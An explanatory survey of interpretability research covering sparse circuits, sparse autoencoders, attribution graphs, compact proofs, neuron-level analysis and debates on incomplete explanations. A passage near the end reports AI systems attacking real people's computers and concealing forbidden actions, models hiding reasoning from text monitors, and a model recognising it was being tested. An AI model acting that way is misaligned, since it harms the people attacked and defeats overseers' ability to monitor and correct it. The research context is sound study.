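The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. It works as follows:

1. Two neurons in the first layer read the token that opens the text. One is positive for either kind of quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head decides which earlier token to use. It looks for a high value from the first neuron, so it picks out the opening mark and ignores the words in between.
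3. The head copies the second neuron's value from the opening mark to the current position.
4. A positive value raises the score for a closing double mark, and a negative value raises the score for a single one.

A person can check this by hand, which is very unusual for a language model. But the main parts of the circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses only nine of them, so the account doesn't cover everything those parts do.

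Understanding a second circuit let the researchers predict one of the model's mistakes. The model has to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list sits inside another. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and uses two brackets if the average is high. Suppose the cut-off is 0.15. Two open brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly uses two. Among forty tokens they give 0.05, so it should wrongly use one. The real model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

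This circuit was harder to isolate. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts that the researchers left out of the description have another 1,217. The researchers could only partly explain a third circuit, which tracks what type of variable a name refers to. Each of the three took a researcher about a day, and they had been chosen because they looked simple.

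### Capability, sparsity and size

Gao and colleagues measured capability by how well a model predicts code in general, and interpretability by the average number of connections in its circuits. If the total size stays fixed, setting more weights to zero gives smaller circuits and worse predictions. If the number of non-zero weights stays fixed and the network gets wider, capability and interpretability both improve. The wider network has more places to put the same number of connections, and each neuron has fewer.

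Making a network bigger can therefore make it easier to understand, at least on these tasks. But the researchers couldn't keep the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed this as a problem in November 2026.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that Nvidia's H100 chip does about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on the circuits better suited to scattered ones. Gao and colleagues expect some savings from better software, but they say networks with scattered weights are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

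Limiting the number of active neurons, rather than connections, may sacrifice less. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories, with 8,192 neurons in each layer's main block and at most eight of them active at a time. A language model described what activated each neuron, then used its description to guess which new passages would activate it. Its guesses were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model that predicted the stories equally well. The dense model needed only 1,024 neurons per layer, an eighth as many as the sparse model.

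### Do the circuits describe the network?

A small circuit that does a task may not be what the full network uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and again found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. Drori then searched for a circuit that does a nonsensical task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this correctly over 95% of the time, while the sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", took about ten nodes. By choosing which of thousands of nodes to switch off, the search can produce a behaviour that the full network doesn't have.

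Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun should match the first name's gender. In every sentence used for the search, the two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Drori repeated the search 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target. Many of those circuits gave almost no probability to the right pronoun when both names had the same gender, although the full network got such sentences right 81% of the time.

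Drori faults the search for circuits, not sparse training itself. In these experiments, switching a node off meant setting it to zero instead of to its average, which gave smaller but perhaps less faithful circuits. Gao and colleagues also call their own test of faithfulness imperfect. Korznikov and colleagues find their circuits by setting neurons to zero, so those circuits may also be less faithful.

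### Readable parts and unreadable wholes

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined individual weights rather than circuits, across all kinds of text. They set one weight at a time to zero, found the places where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for those places, such as "the token is a three-digit number". A rule counted as good if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage and restoring it only elsewhere undid at most 25%.

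On new text, short rules reliably predicted when a weight mattered for 15% of the non-zero weights in one of OpenAI's sparse models and 9.6% in Drori's sparse model. This compares with 1.5% in Drori's dense model and 0.4% in another dense model. The true shares may be higher, because the rules could refer only to nearby tokens. Sparse training clearly helps, but most non-zero weights in even the better sparse model still had no reliable short rule. The rules also don't describe what a weight does when it matters.

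A complete set of descriptions would make the network decomposable in Lipton's sense, but not simulatable. Suppose a model has 10 million non-zero weights and each has a perfect one-line description. At five seconds a line, reading them all would take nearly seven years of full-time work, and the reader would still have to work out how the weights act together. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that large parts of the sparse models' computation remain uninterpreted.

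All these models are far smaller than the strongest ones. OpenAI's downloadable *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025* has about 400 million weights, including zeros, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, 7,000 times as many. Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion weights per token, over a thousand times the tens of millions of non-zero weights at which sparse models stop being readable. Steerling-8B is closer in size, with about a thirteenth of the number of weights Kimi K3 uses per token, but most of its computation is as opaque as any other network's.

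Gao and colleagues hope to build a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020. They say that training a readable frontier model with their method is infeasible, and they acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. Suzuki and Wang's inequality also suggests that there may be no simple description of how a network does tasks that demand complex outputs, however sparse the network is.

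## How much of a large trained network can be explained afterwards?

Nobody can yet train a frontier language model whose workings people can read, so researchers also try to explain ordinary networks after training. Mechanistic interpretability aims to describe the steps inside a network that produce its outputs, which is more ambitious than only imitating the outputs, as a surrogate tree does for a forest. To describe those steps, researchers need parts of the network that a person can name.

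Neurons are the obvious candidates because each produces a single number, its activation, but many neurons respond to things that seem unrelated. In one well-known case, a single neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the front ends of cars, according to Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The activation alone doesn't show which of the two the neuron is responding to.

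### Superposition

The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. Here, a feature is anything the network represents internally, such as whether a text is about loans, rather than a column of a table.

Suppose a network has only two neurons but needs to represent three topics. It can give each topic its own pattern of activations.

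| Topic | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | 1 | 0 |
| Music | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Paris | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 responds to all three topics, so no single name fits it. A later layer can still recover the topic by multiplying the two activations by a topic's pattern and adding the results. For a text about loans, this gives 1 for loans and −0.5 for each of the others, and ReLU turns the negative scores into zeros. For a text about both loans and music, the two patterns add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and loans and music each score only about 0.5. Superposition therefore works well only if few features are active at once. A network with thousands of neurons can hold many more patterns that interfere only slightly.

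### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. They run the original network on a large amount of text and record the activations at one layer. The autoencoder then learns to rewrite each list of activations $x$ as a much longer list $f$ in which most entries are zero. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard form, here with ReLU:

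$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad\qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first equation estimates which features are active and how strongly. The second adds up their patterns, which are the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, to rebuild the activations. In the example, $W_{\text{dec}}$ would have three columns, one per topic, and $f$ would be (1, 0, 0) for a text about loans.

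Training minimises a loss with two parts, which *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) writes as

$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\, \lVert W_{\text{dec},i} \rVert$$

The first part is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on every active feature. The penalty includes the length of the feature's pattern because training could otherwise lower it by halving $f_i$ and doubling the pattern. Like the lasso's penalty, it removes weak features but also shrinks the remaining ones. Some newer autoencoders avoid this shrinkage by keeping only the $k$ largest entries of $f$.

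Raising $\lambda$ gives a shorter description but a worse reconstruction, and the data don't seem to determine the right setting. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports a smooth trade-off, with no point at which adding more features suddenly stops helping. It presents this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split activations into sparse features.

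Researchers name a feature by reading the passages that activate it, but a plausible name is weak evidence that they have understood the feature. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that several popular methods, including sparse autoencoders, can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

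### What the reconstruction leaves out

A stricter test is to replace the real activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and let the network finish its computation. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), OpenAI's researchers did this to GPT-4 with an autoencoder of 16 million features, and GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of the computation. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that the usual result was equivalent to using less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the training computation. Both figures are for one autoencoder at one layer. Following a calculation from layer to layer requires several autoencoders at once, which may make the predictions even worse.

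Papers often report "loss recovered", which makes the damage look small. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, rises to 2.2 with the reconstruction, and would rise to 10 if the layer's activations were all zero. The reconstruction then recovers 7.8 of the 8 points, or 97.5%. But as language models improve, each further drop in loss takes far more computation, so the missing 0.2 can represent most of the computation used in training. Converting loss into computation is rough, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind noted in a reply to Bushnaq that the right curve for the conversion is typically hard to find.

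Some concepts are lost because the autoencoder has no entry for them. Adding entries captures more of the model, but it also tends to split features into narrower ones, which breaks up the concepts a reader cares about. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a related method to look for a feature that makes Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku say "during". They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with that word and found no feature that was active on all twelve. They also found that features became less general as their number grew.

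### Replacing part of the model

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network but not how the network computes them. A transcoder does more. It takes the input to a layer's main block of neurons and predicts the block's output, so its sparse features can stand in for the neurons. Ameisen and colleagues built a version in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to that layer and every later one. Its loss again has two parts:

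$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat y^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell,\,i} \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

Here $y^{\ell}$ is the real output of the neurons in layer $\ell$, $\hat y^{\ell}$ is the prediction, and $a_i^{\ell}$ is the strength of feature $i$. Because tanh levels off at 1, each feature adds at most $\lambda$ to the penalty, however active it is, so the penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active features.

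Ameisen and colleagues trained 10 million features for a small 18-layer language model, with an average of 88 active per token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they trained 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

The replacement model is the network with transcoder features in place of neurons. On a varied set of prompts, the replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original half the time. The set included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens. Still, a replacement that differs from the original on half of the harder cases is a poor guide to it.

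To explain the response to a particular prompt, the researchers therefore correct the replacement. They add an error term wherever its activations differ from the original's, and they copy the original's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words. The error terms guarantee that the corrected version gives exactly the original's output for that prompt, much as Steerling-8B's remainder guarantees that its sum is exact, so the match is not evidence that the features are right.

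### Attribution graphs

With attention fixed, the total input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, error terms and words. Researchers can draw these contributions as arrows, which gives an attribution graph. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used such graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The main path works as follows:

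1. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas.
2. The word "capital" activates features that prepare the model to name a capital city.
3. Together, these activate features that make it say "Austin".

The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin. To check the main path, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California, which they had found with a similar sentence about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the step through Texas, because they changed the original model and not only its replacement.

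Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the graphs revealed only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They also say the published cases are a biased sample.

One reason is that nobody can read a whole graph, which can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues cut away the parts that matter least and measured what remained with a completeness score, roughly the share of the important inputs that come from features rather than from error terms or deleted parts. For one prompt, which asked for an acronym, the results were:

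| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The error terms feed into later features, but nothing explains where they came from. In one case, someone asked for malware using scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source. They call such unexplained activity "dark matter". It is likely to be largest on unusual inputs, which are often the ones safety researchers most want to understand.

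Because the graph copies the model's attention patterns, it also doesn't explain why the model attended to particular words. If a story mentions Aunt Sally and later says "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the prediction, but not that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question, the graph shows that the model picked B because it had marked B as correct, but not how it determined this. The graph also shows only active features, although some answers depend on features that other features have suppressed.

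The corrected replacement can match the original while working differently. When Ameisen and colleagues changed the same features in both, the effects one layer later were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew significantly over further layers.

### Concept explanations for image models

Explanations of image classifiers often use concepts too, such as a car's wheels, windows and headlights. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, tested seven methods that find such concepts automatically. Each method gave five concepts for every class, with an importance for each. Kumar and Ahuja multiplied each concept's strength in an image by its importance and added up the results, because a reader would have to do much the same. They then converted the scores to probabilities $\hat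 p_i$ and compared them with the classifier's own probabilities $p_i$:

$$\text{error} = \frac12 \sum_i \lvert p_i - \hat p_i \rvert$$

The error is 0 when the explanation's probabilities match the classifier's exactly and 1 when they don't overlap at all. Suppose the classifier gives 70% to cat, 20% to dog and 10% to fox, and the explanation gives 50%, 20% and 30%. Both choose cat, but the error is 0.2. The table shows the average error for a classifier of everyday objects, and how often the explanation and the classifier chose the same class.

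| Method | Error | Same top class |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |

Four methods agree with the classifier on the top class about 99% of the time, but their errors range from 0.195 to 0.628. Someone who used ICE to explain why the classifier nearly called a cat a fox could be badly misled. On a network that estimates age from a photograph, the sparse autoencoder's explanation differed from the network's own estimate by 3.67 years on average.

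These methods had scored well on earlier tests, partly because the tests were too easy. Kumar and Ahuja took a perfect explanation, built from the weights of the classifier's last layer, and replaced its importances with random numbers. The randomized explanation still got a perfect score on one earlier test, because that test never used the importances. On their own measure it had an error of 0.862, although it still chose the right top class 97.5% of the time.

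These results concern only the last layer, which is already linear and so should be the easiest to explain. Adding concepts steadily improved only MCD and HU-MCD, and their gains soon levelled off. But the measure is strict because it allows only a weighted sum, and most of the methods are designed to find concepts that reconstruct the classifier's activations rather than its outputs.

### Proofs as a test of understanding

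Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, developed a way to measure how good an explanation of a network's internal steps is. They used the explanation to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy, then recorded the length of the proof and the bound it established. A good explanation should allow a short proof of a high bound.

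Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention layer, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks are right 99.92% of the time. They give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, and copy whichever number gets the most. For 12, 40, 7 and 25, nearly all the attention goes to 40. If the two largest numbers are 40 and 39, 40 still gets more than three times as much as 39.

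There are only $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so the simplest proof runs the network on all of them. This gives the exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how the network works. Shorter proofs use the explanation to skip cases, but they must allow for the worst possible effect of anything the explanation leaves out.

| Proof | Calculations | Proven accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
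|---|---|---|---|
| Runs every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1 billion |
| Treats attention and copying separately | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Uses the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Also simplifies attention and the direct path | 2 million | 28.3% | 8,000 |

The counts are rounded to powers of two, and the accuracies are averages over the 151 networks. In the last row, the direct path is the connection that bypasses attention. The last column gives the number of values one would still have to look up to describe the network fully, given the proof's assumptions. For the first proof, this is 64 output scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs.

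The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. It relies on the fact that if one of these networks gets certain simpler inputs right, each with at most three different numbers, it must also get the full input right. For example, to prove that the network handles 12, 40, 7 and 25 correctly, one only has to check inputs such as 12, 40, 12 and 25.

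The third proof is another 16 times shorter, but the accuracy it guarantees drops from 95.3% to 70.2% because the explanation can't rule out mistakes that the networks seldom make. The fourth proof is no shorter in practice, because the researchers found no short argument for the copying step and still had to calculate it in full.

Better understanding does improve the guarantee. The third proof uses the fact that some parts of the network barely react to one of their inputs. Without that fact, a proof of the same length guarantees only 34.9%. Proofs of the same length also tended to give higher guarantees for networks that fit the simple description of attention more closely. For this reason, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading the accuracy and simplicity of mechanistic explanations.

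Gross and colleagues think the main obstacle is small errors with no pattern. Suppose an explanation ignores 100 effects, each worth at most 0.01 in either direction. If the effects are independent, they mostly cancel and the total is usually around 0.1. But a proof has to allow for all of them pointing the same way, for a total of 1.0. When the researchers simplified each of the matrices behind attention separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof guaranteed nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. If so, the problem will be worse in networks with many layers than in theirs, which had only one. They suggest that future work might settle for guarantees about typical errors instead of the worst case.

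### From complete accounts to partial tools

Results like these help explain why the largest interpretability teams have adopted more modest goals. Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult to produce, while translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic also changed its goals because the need for explanations is urgent. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what drove those decisions. Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so someone who monitors only the text may miss important reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

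Anthropic's team now favours work that could help within about 18 months. The company already runs monitors based on the team's tools for turning activity into text, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. One tool, the Jacobian lens, lists the concepts a model is representing at a given point. It does this using an average, over many positions in text, of how small changes in a middle layer affect later layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that works mostly by discarding the kinds of activity that give poor readings. In the Dallas example, a lens of this kind might show "Texas" without showing how the model got there or what it did next.

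In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues explain that Google DeepMind's team, which changed course a year earlier, now tries to work directly on problems that matter for safety and to measure its progress with experiments. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that one influence was Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model recognised that it was being tested.

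Researchers at the company Goodfire have come to nearly the opposite conclusion. Cammarata, who helped discover the circuit that researchers first took as evidence of superposition, now argues that they misread it. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, an image network used in much of the early research, with modern changes to its design but the same size and data. At least 99% of the neurons in its last layer were then easy to interpret, while almost none had been before. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting their positive and negative activations separately. Many apparent mixtures turn out to be extensions of one idea. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If this is right, researchers can study the network itself instead of an imperfect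 replacement.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the claim on a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised its loss by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote short descriptions of neurons, and another model used these to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers switched off a neuron and substituted activations simulated from its description, they reversed 73% of the recoverable damage, at least where the neuron was strongly active.

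These results are far better than earlier ones, but they are still incomplete. In 2023, an OpenAI project could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. A 2.9% rise in loss may correspond to a good deal of computation, for the reason Bushnaq gave. It is also fairly easy to tell the passages that most activate a neuron from random text if the neuron responds to something like Colorado. The 73% figure is for one neuron at a time. If every neuron were replaced with its description, the errors might build up from layer to layer, as they did in Anthropic's replacement models. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

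The claims remain in dispute. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI and Goodfire discussed an acquisition or partnership. In the forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters points out that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether the methods work on those labs' unpublished designs, but expects that at least some of them do.

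Some support comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme. It looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output rather than at what activates it. One neuron has triggers that look unrelated, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the name "John" in both cases. In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

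Neurons can also be useful tools, within limits. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used them to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to study methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge about hacking, and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

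## When is an incomplete explanation good enough?

The largest interpretability teams now build tools that only partly explain a model. These tools are worth having only if an incomplete explanation can help. Rudin doubts that it can in high-stakes decisions such as bail, parole or medical treatment. She argues that an explanation of a black box "must be wrong". Some philosophers reply that a wrong explanation can still give understanding, and others that a well-tested model needs no explanation.

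### Must an explanation be wrong?

Rudin argues that if an explanation were completely faithful to a model, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. If it isn't completely faithful, it is wrong about some inputs. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, so in her view one can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

Two models can compute the same function but be written very differently, like the million-leaf tree for parity and the single question that can replace it. A fully faithful explanation can therefore be much clearer than the model it explains. Rudin says the original model would be interpretable in such a case, but nobody could understand the million-leaf tree until someone found the shorter description.

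This objection doesn't change her practical advice. A lender with an exact and readable restatement of its forest might as well use that instead. But a function with no short description has no such restatement, and any surrogate short enough to read will be wrong for some inputs.

Rudin defines an explanation as a separate model that is supposed to replicate most of the black box's behaviour, but not every explanation is a surrogate of this kind. When the lender tells an applicant that the forest would have approved her with debts at 38% of her income and everything else unchanged, it is reporting what the forest outputs for those inputs. The statement is therefore true, even though it leaves out nearly everything about the forest.

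Omissions can still make an explanation useless, as Rudin shows with two saliency maps of one photograph. One map highlights the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a transverse flute, yet they look essentially the same. Both show which parts of the photograph the network uses, but not how it uses them.

The argument that 90% agreement justifies distrusting everything is weaker. The lender can run both the forest and the surrogate on each applicant to find which tenth of the outputs differ, though it still won't know whether the models agree for the same reasons on the rest. A poor surrogate gives someone a reason to distrust the forest only if they trusted it because of the surrogate.

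Rudin has other arguments that don't require explanations to be wrong, and they seem stronger. The COMPAS re-arrest score needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, independently of each other, about 73% of forms contain a mistake, compared with 5% for a model that needs five entries. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to account for that themselves, but Rudin thinks many may not know that COMPAS leaves it out. They would see the omission at once in a transparent model. Anyone who suspects a fault in a black box explained by a surrogate also has two models to troubleshoot.

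### Explanations as idealised models

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts that a LIME explanation works differently from the black box and sometimes disagrees with it. He denies that this prevents it from giving real understanding, because successful scientific models have the same two faults. His main example is the ideal gas law,

$$PV = nRT$$

which relates the pressure $P$, volume $V$ and temperature $T$ of an amount $n$ of gas, with $R$ a constant. The law treats molecules as if they took up no space and never attracted each other. The van der Waals equation corrects for both. For 44 grams of carbon dioxide at 27°C in a 25-litre container, the two equations give pressures within half a percent of each other. In a half-litre container, the ideal gas law gives about 50 bar and the van der Waals equation about 40. A student who knows only the simple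 law still understands something about gases.

Fleisher thinks such deliberate falsehoods, called idealisations, help in three ways. They make a model simple enough to grasp. They can show which factors don't matter, as the gas law does by setting attraction between molecules to zero. They can also remove real influences that would obscure a pattern. For example, biologists who study why vampire bats share food use a model with an infinite population that reproduces asexually, which makes it easier to see how sharing benefits the bats in the long run. He argues that LIME does all three when it replaces a network with a short sum, gives unimportant features a weight of zero and ignores changes too large to be useful to an applicant.

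The zeros are the weakest part of the comparison. In the gas law, a zero marks an effect that is negligible under known conditions. LIME keeps a limited number of features, so a feature may get a zero only because it ranked eleventh when the limit was ten. Physicists also know where the gas law fails, but a LIME explanation doesn't come with that information. Fleisher concedes that LIME and SHAP often seem to give conflicting explanations of the same decision, that some methods can be manipulated, and that successful uses may currently be rare. He claims only that nothing rules out successful uses in principle. That seems right, but anyone who relies on a particular explanation still has to show that it is a good one.

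Other philosophers have replied similarly. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, also points out that science has not traditionally required strict fidelity to the truth, and tries to distinguish legitimate idealisations from deceptive explanations. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, defends the field's habit of putting interpretability ahead of completeness as broadly the right approach to deep networks. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) noted the same resemblance to science but, as Fleisher reports, took it as a reason to doubt that most of these methods give understanding, with counterfactual explanations as the exception.

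Rudin would probably answer that someone refused a loan needs the actual reason for her own refusal. A surrogate like the one that checked whether applicants rent their homes can give her a false reason.

A lender can often replace its forest with an additive model that is about as accurate, whereas physicists can't replace carbon dioxide with a simpler gas that behaves in nearly the same way. An idealised explanation of the forest therefore has to be judged against an exact explanation of the additive model. Fleisher's argument is stronger for photographs and text, where no comparable transparent model exists.

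### Is a well-tested model enough?

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. They relied on evidence that the drugs helped. *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) calls the same attitude towards machine learning "reliabilism" and describes its rationale as a consistency argument: if medicine accepts treatments nobody can explain, it should judge models by the same standards of evidence.

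Supporters add that convincing explanations can mislead. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, and it took clinical trials to show they were wrong. If a black box detects a disease more reliably than a readable model, choosing the readable one means missing cases. Some writers therefore call a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice".

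A related argument is that people want interpretability as a means to some other goal, which they can often reach without it. A lender can test whether its random forest discriminates against women without understanding how the forest works. It can compare error rates for men and women, and rerun applications with only the gender changed.

However, a test covers only the conditions in which somebody ran it. Suppose the forest gives high scores to people in one postcode because a mine there has paid good wages for decades. The forest passes every test on past borrowers, but then the mine closes. The lender may need a year of missed payments to discover the problem, whereas a loan officer who could see how much the postcode counted would know immediately that the score was out of date. The comparison with aspirin is weak here because human bodies change more slowly than local economies.

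Reliabilists can reply that, in the pneumonia case, the low predicted risk for patients with asthma was correct under the usual care. It would have become dangerous only if a hospital had used it to decide who should receive that care, which was a different task that nobody had tested. Regulators could therefore approve each model for specific tasks, as they approve drugs for specific conditions, and require further checks after its release. This is sensible, but somebody has to notice that the tasks differ. The researchers noticed here because one of their models had a readable rule about asthma.

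Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, argue that preferring accurate black boxes to interpretable systems could also be a prejudice that leads to deaths, because the benefits of a medical system depend on how doctors and patients interpret its output. Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why reliabilism is not enough*, separate epistemic from moral justification. A good test record may justify a lender in believing that an applicant will default without showing that it is fair to refuse her on those grounds.

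Whether an incomplete explanation is good enough largely depends on whether a person makes the final decision. In a review, Blackman finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes in medicine, but not against every medical tool that lacks an explanation. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make doctors and AI systems more accurate together. The apartment experiments are a reason for caution, since people who could see a model's weights were no better at catching its worst mistake, and sometimes did worse.

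### What different purposes require

Rao proposes that any requirement to explain a model should specify which inputs the explanation must cover, how large its error on them may be, and which kinds of explanation are acceptable. The right choices vary greatly with the purpose.

An applicant who contests a refusal needs statements that are true of her own record and of the changes she could realistically make. If she wants to correct a mistake in her data, she needs to know which entries mattered. If she wants to know what would get her approved next time, a few runs of the forest can show that, though the answer may change when the lender retrains it. A partial account serves both aims if the lender checks it against the forest itself. It is less useful if she wants to argue that the rule is unfair, because then she also needs to know how the forest treats other people.

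An explanation can be quite inaccurate and still help an analyst find a defect, because she only needs a suspicion she can test. If a surrogate uses a suspicious column, she can change that column in real records and see whether the forest's outputs change. A false lead wastes some of her time. A column's absence from a surrogate is much less informative, as the surrogates that left out gender showed, so partial explanations are bad for certifying that a model has no defects.

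In scientific discovery, an explanation has to lead to something true about the world, and faithfulness to the model is neither necessary nor sufficient for that. Even a perfectly faithful account of the pneumonia model would include the false suggestion that asthma protects people, while a crude account of another model might suggest a chemical reaction that turns out to work. Researchers have to test either idea by experiment, so a partial account can provide hypotheses but not evidence for them.

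An incomplete explanation is hardest to justify when people need assurance about rare failures. Suppose a model makes a disastrous mistake on one input in 10,000. A surrogate with 99.9% fidelity could miss every such mistake. Testing would take about 30,000 trials without a failure to give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, and even then only if future inputs resemble the tested ones.

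An incomplete explanation can be good enough if it is exact wherever the user depends on it. A certificate of monotonicity, for example, leaves most of a credit model unexplained, but it holds for every input and so rules out one kind of failure completely.

### What the law requires

Annex III of the European Union's AI Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 13 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. A 2026 amendment postponed the main high-risk duties for Annex III systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). According to the European Parliament's timeline in *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the whole Act will take full effect in 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and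 a Frozen Problem*, considers the amendment more cosmetic than real because it mainly bought time.

Article 50, the Act's other main article on transparency, has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, but not to explain how the system works.

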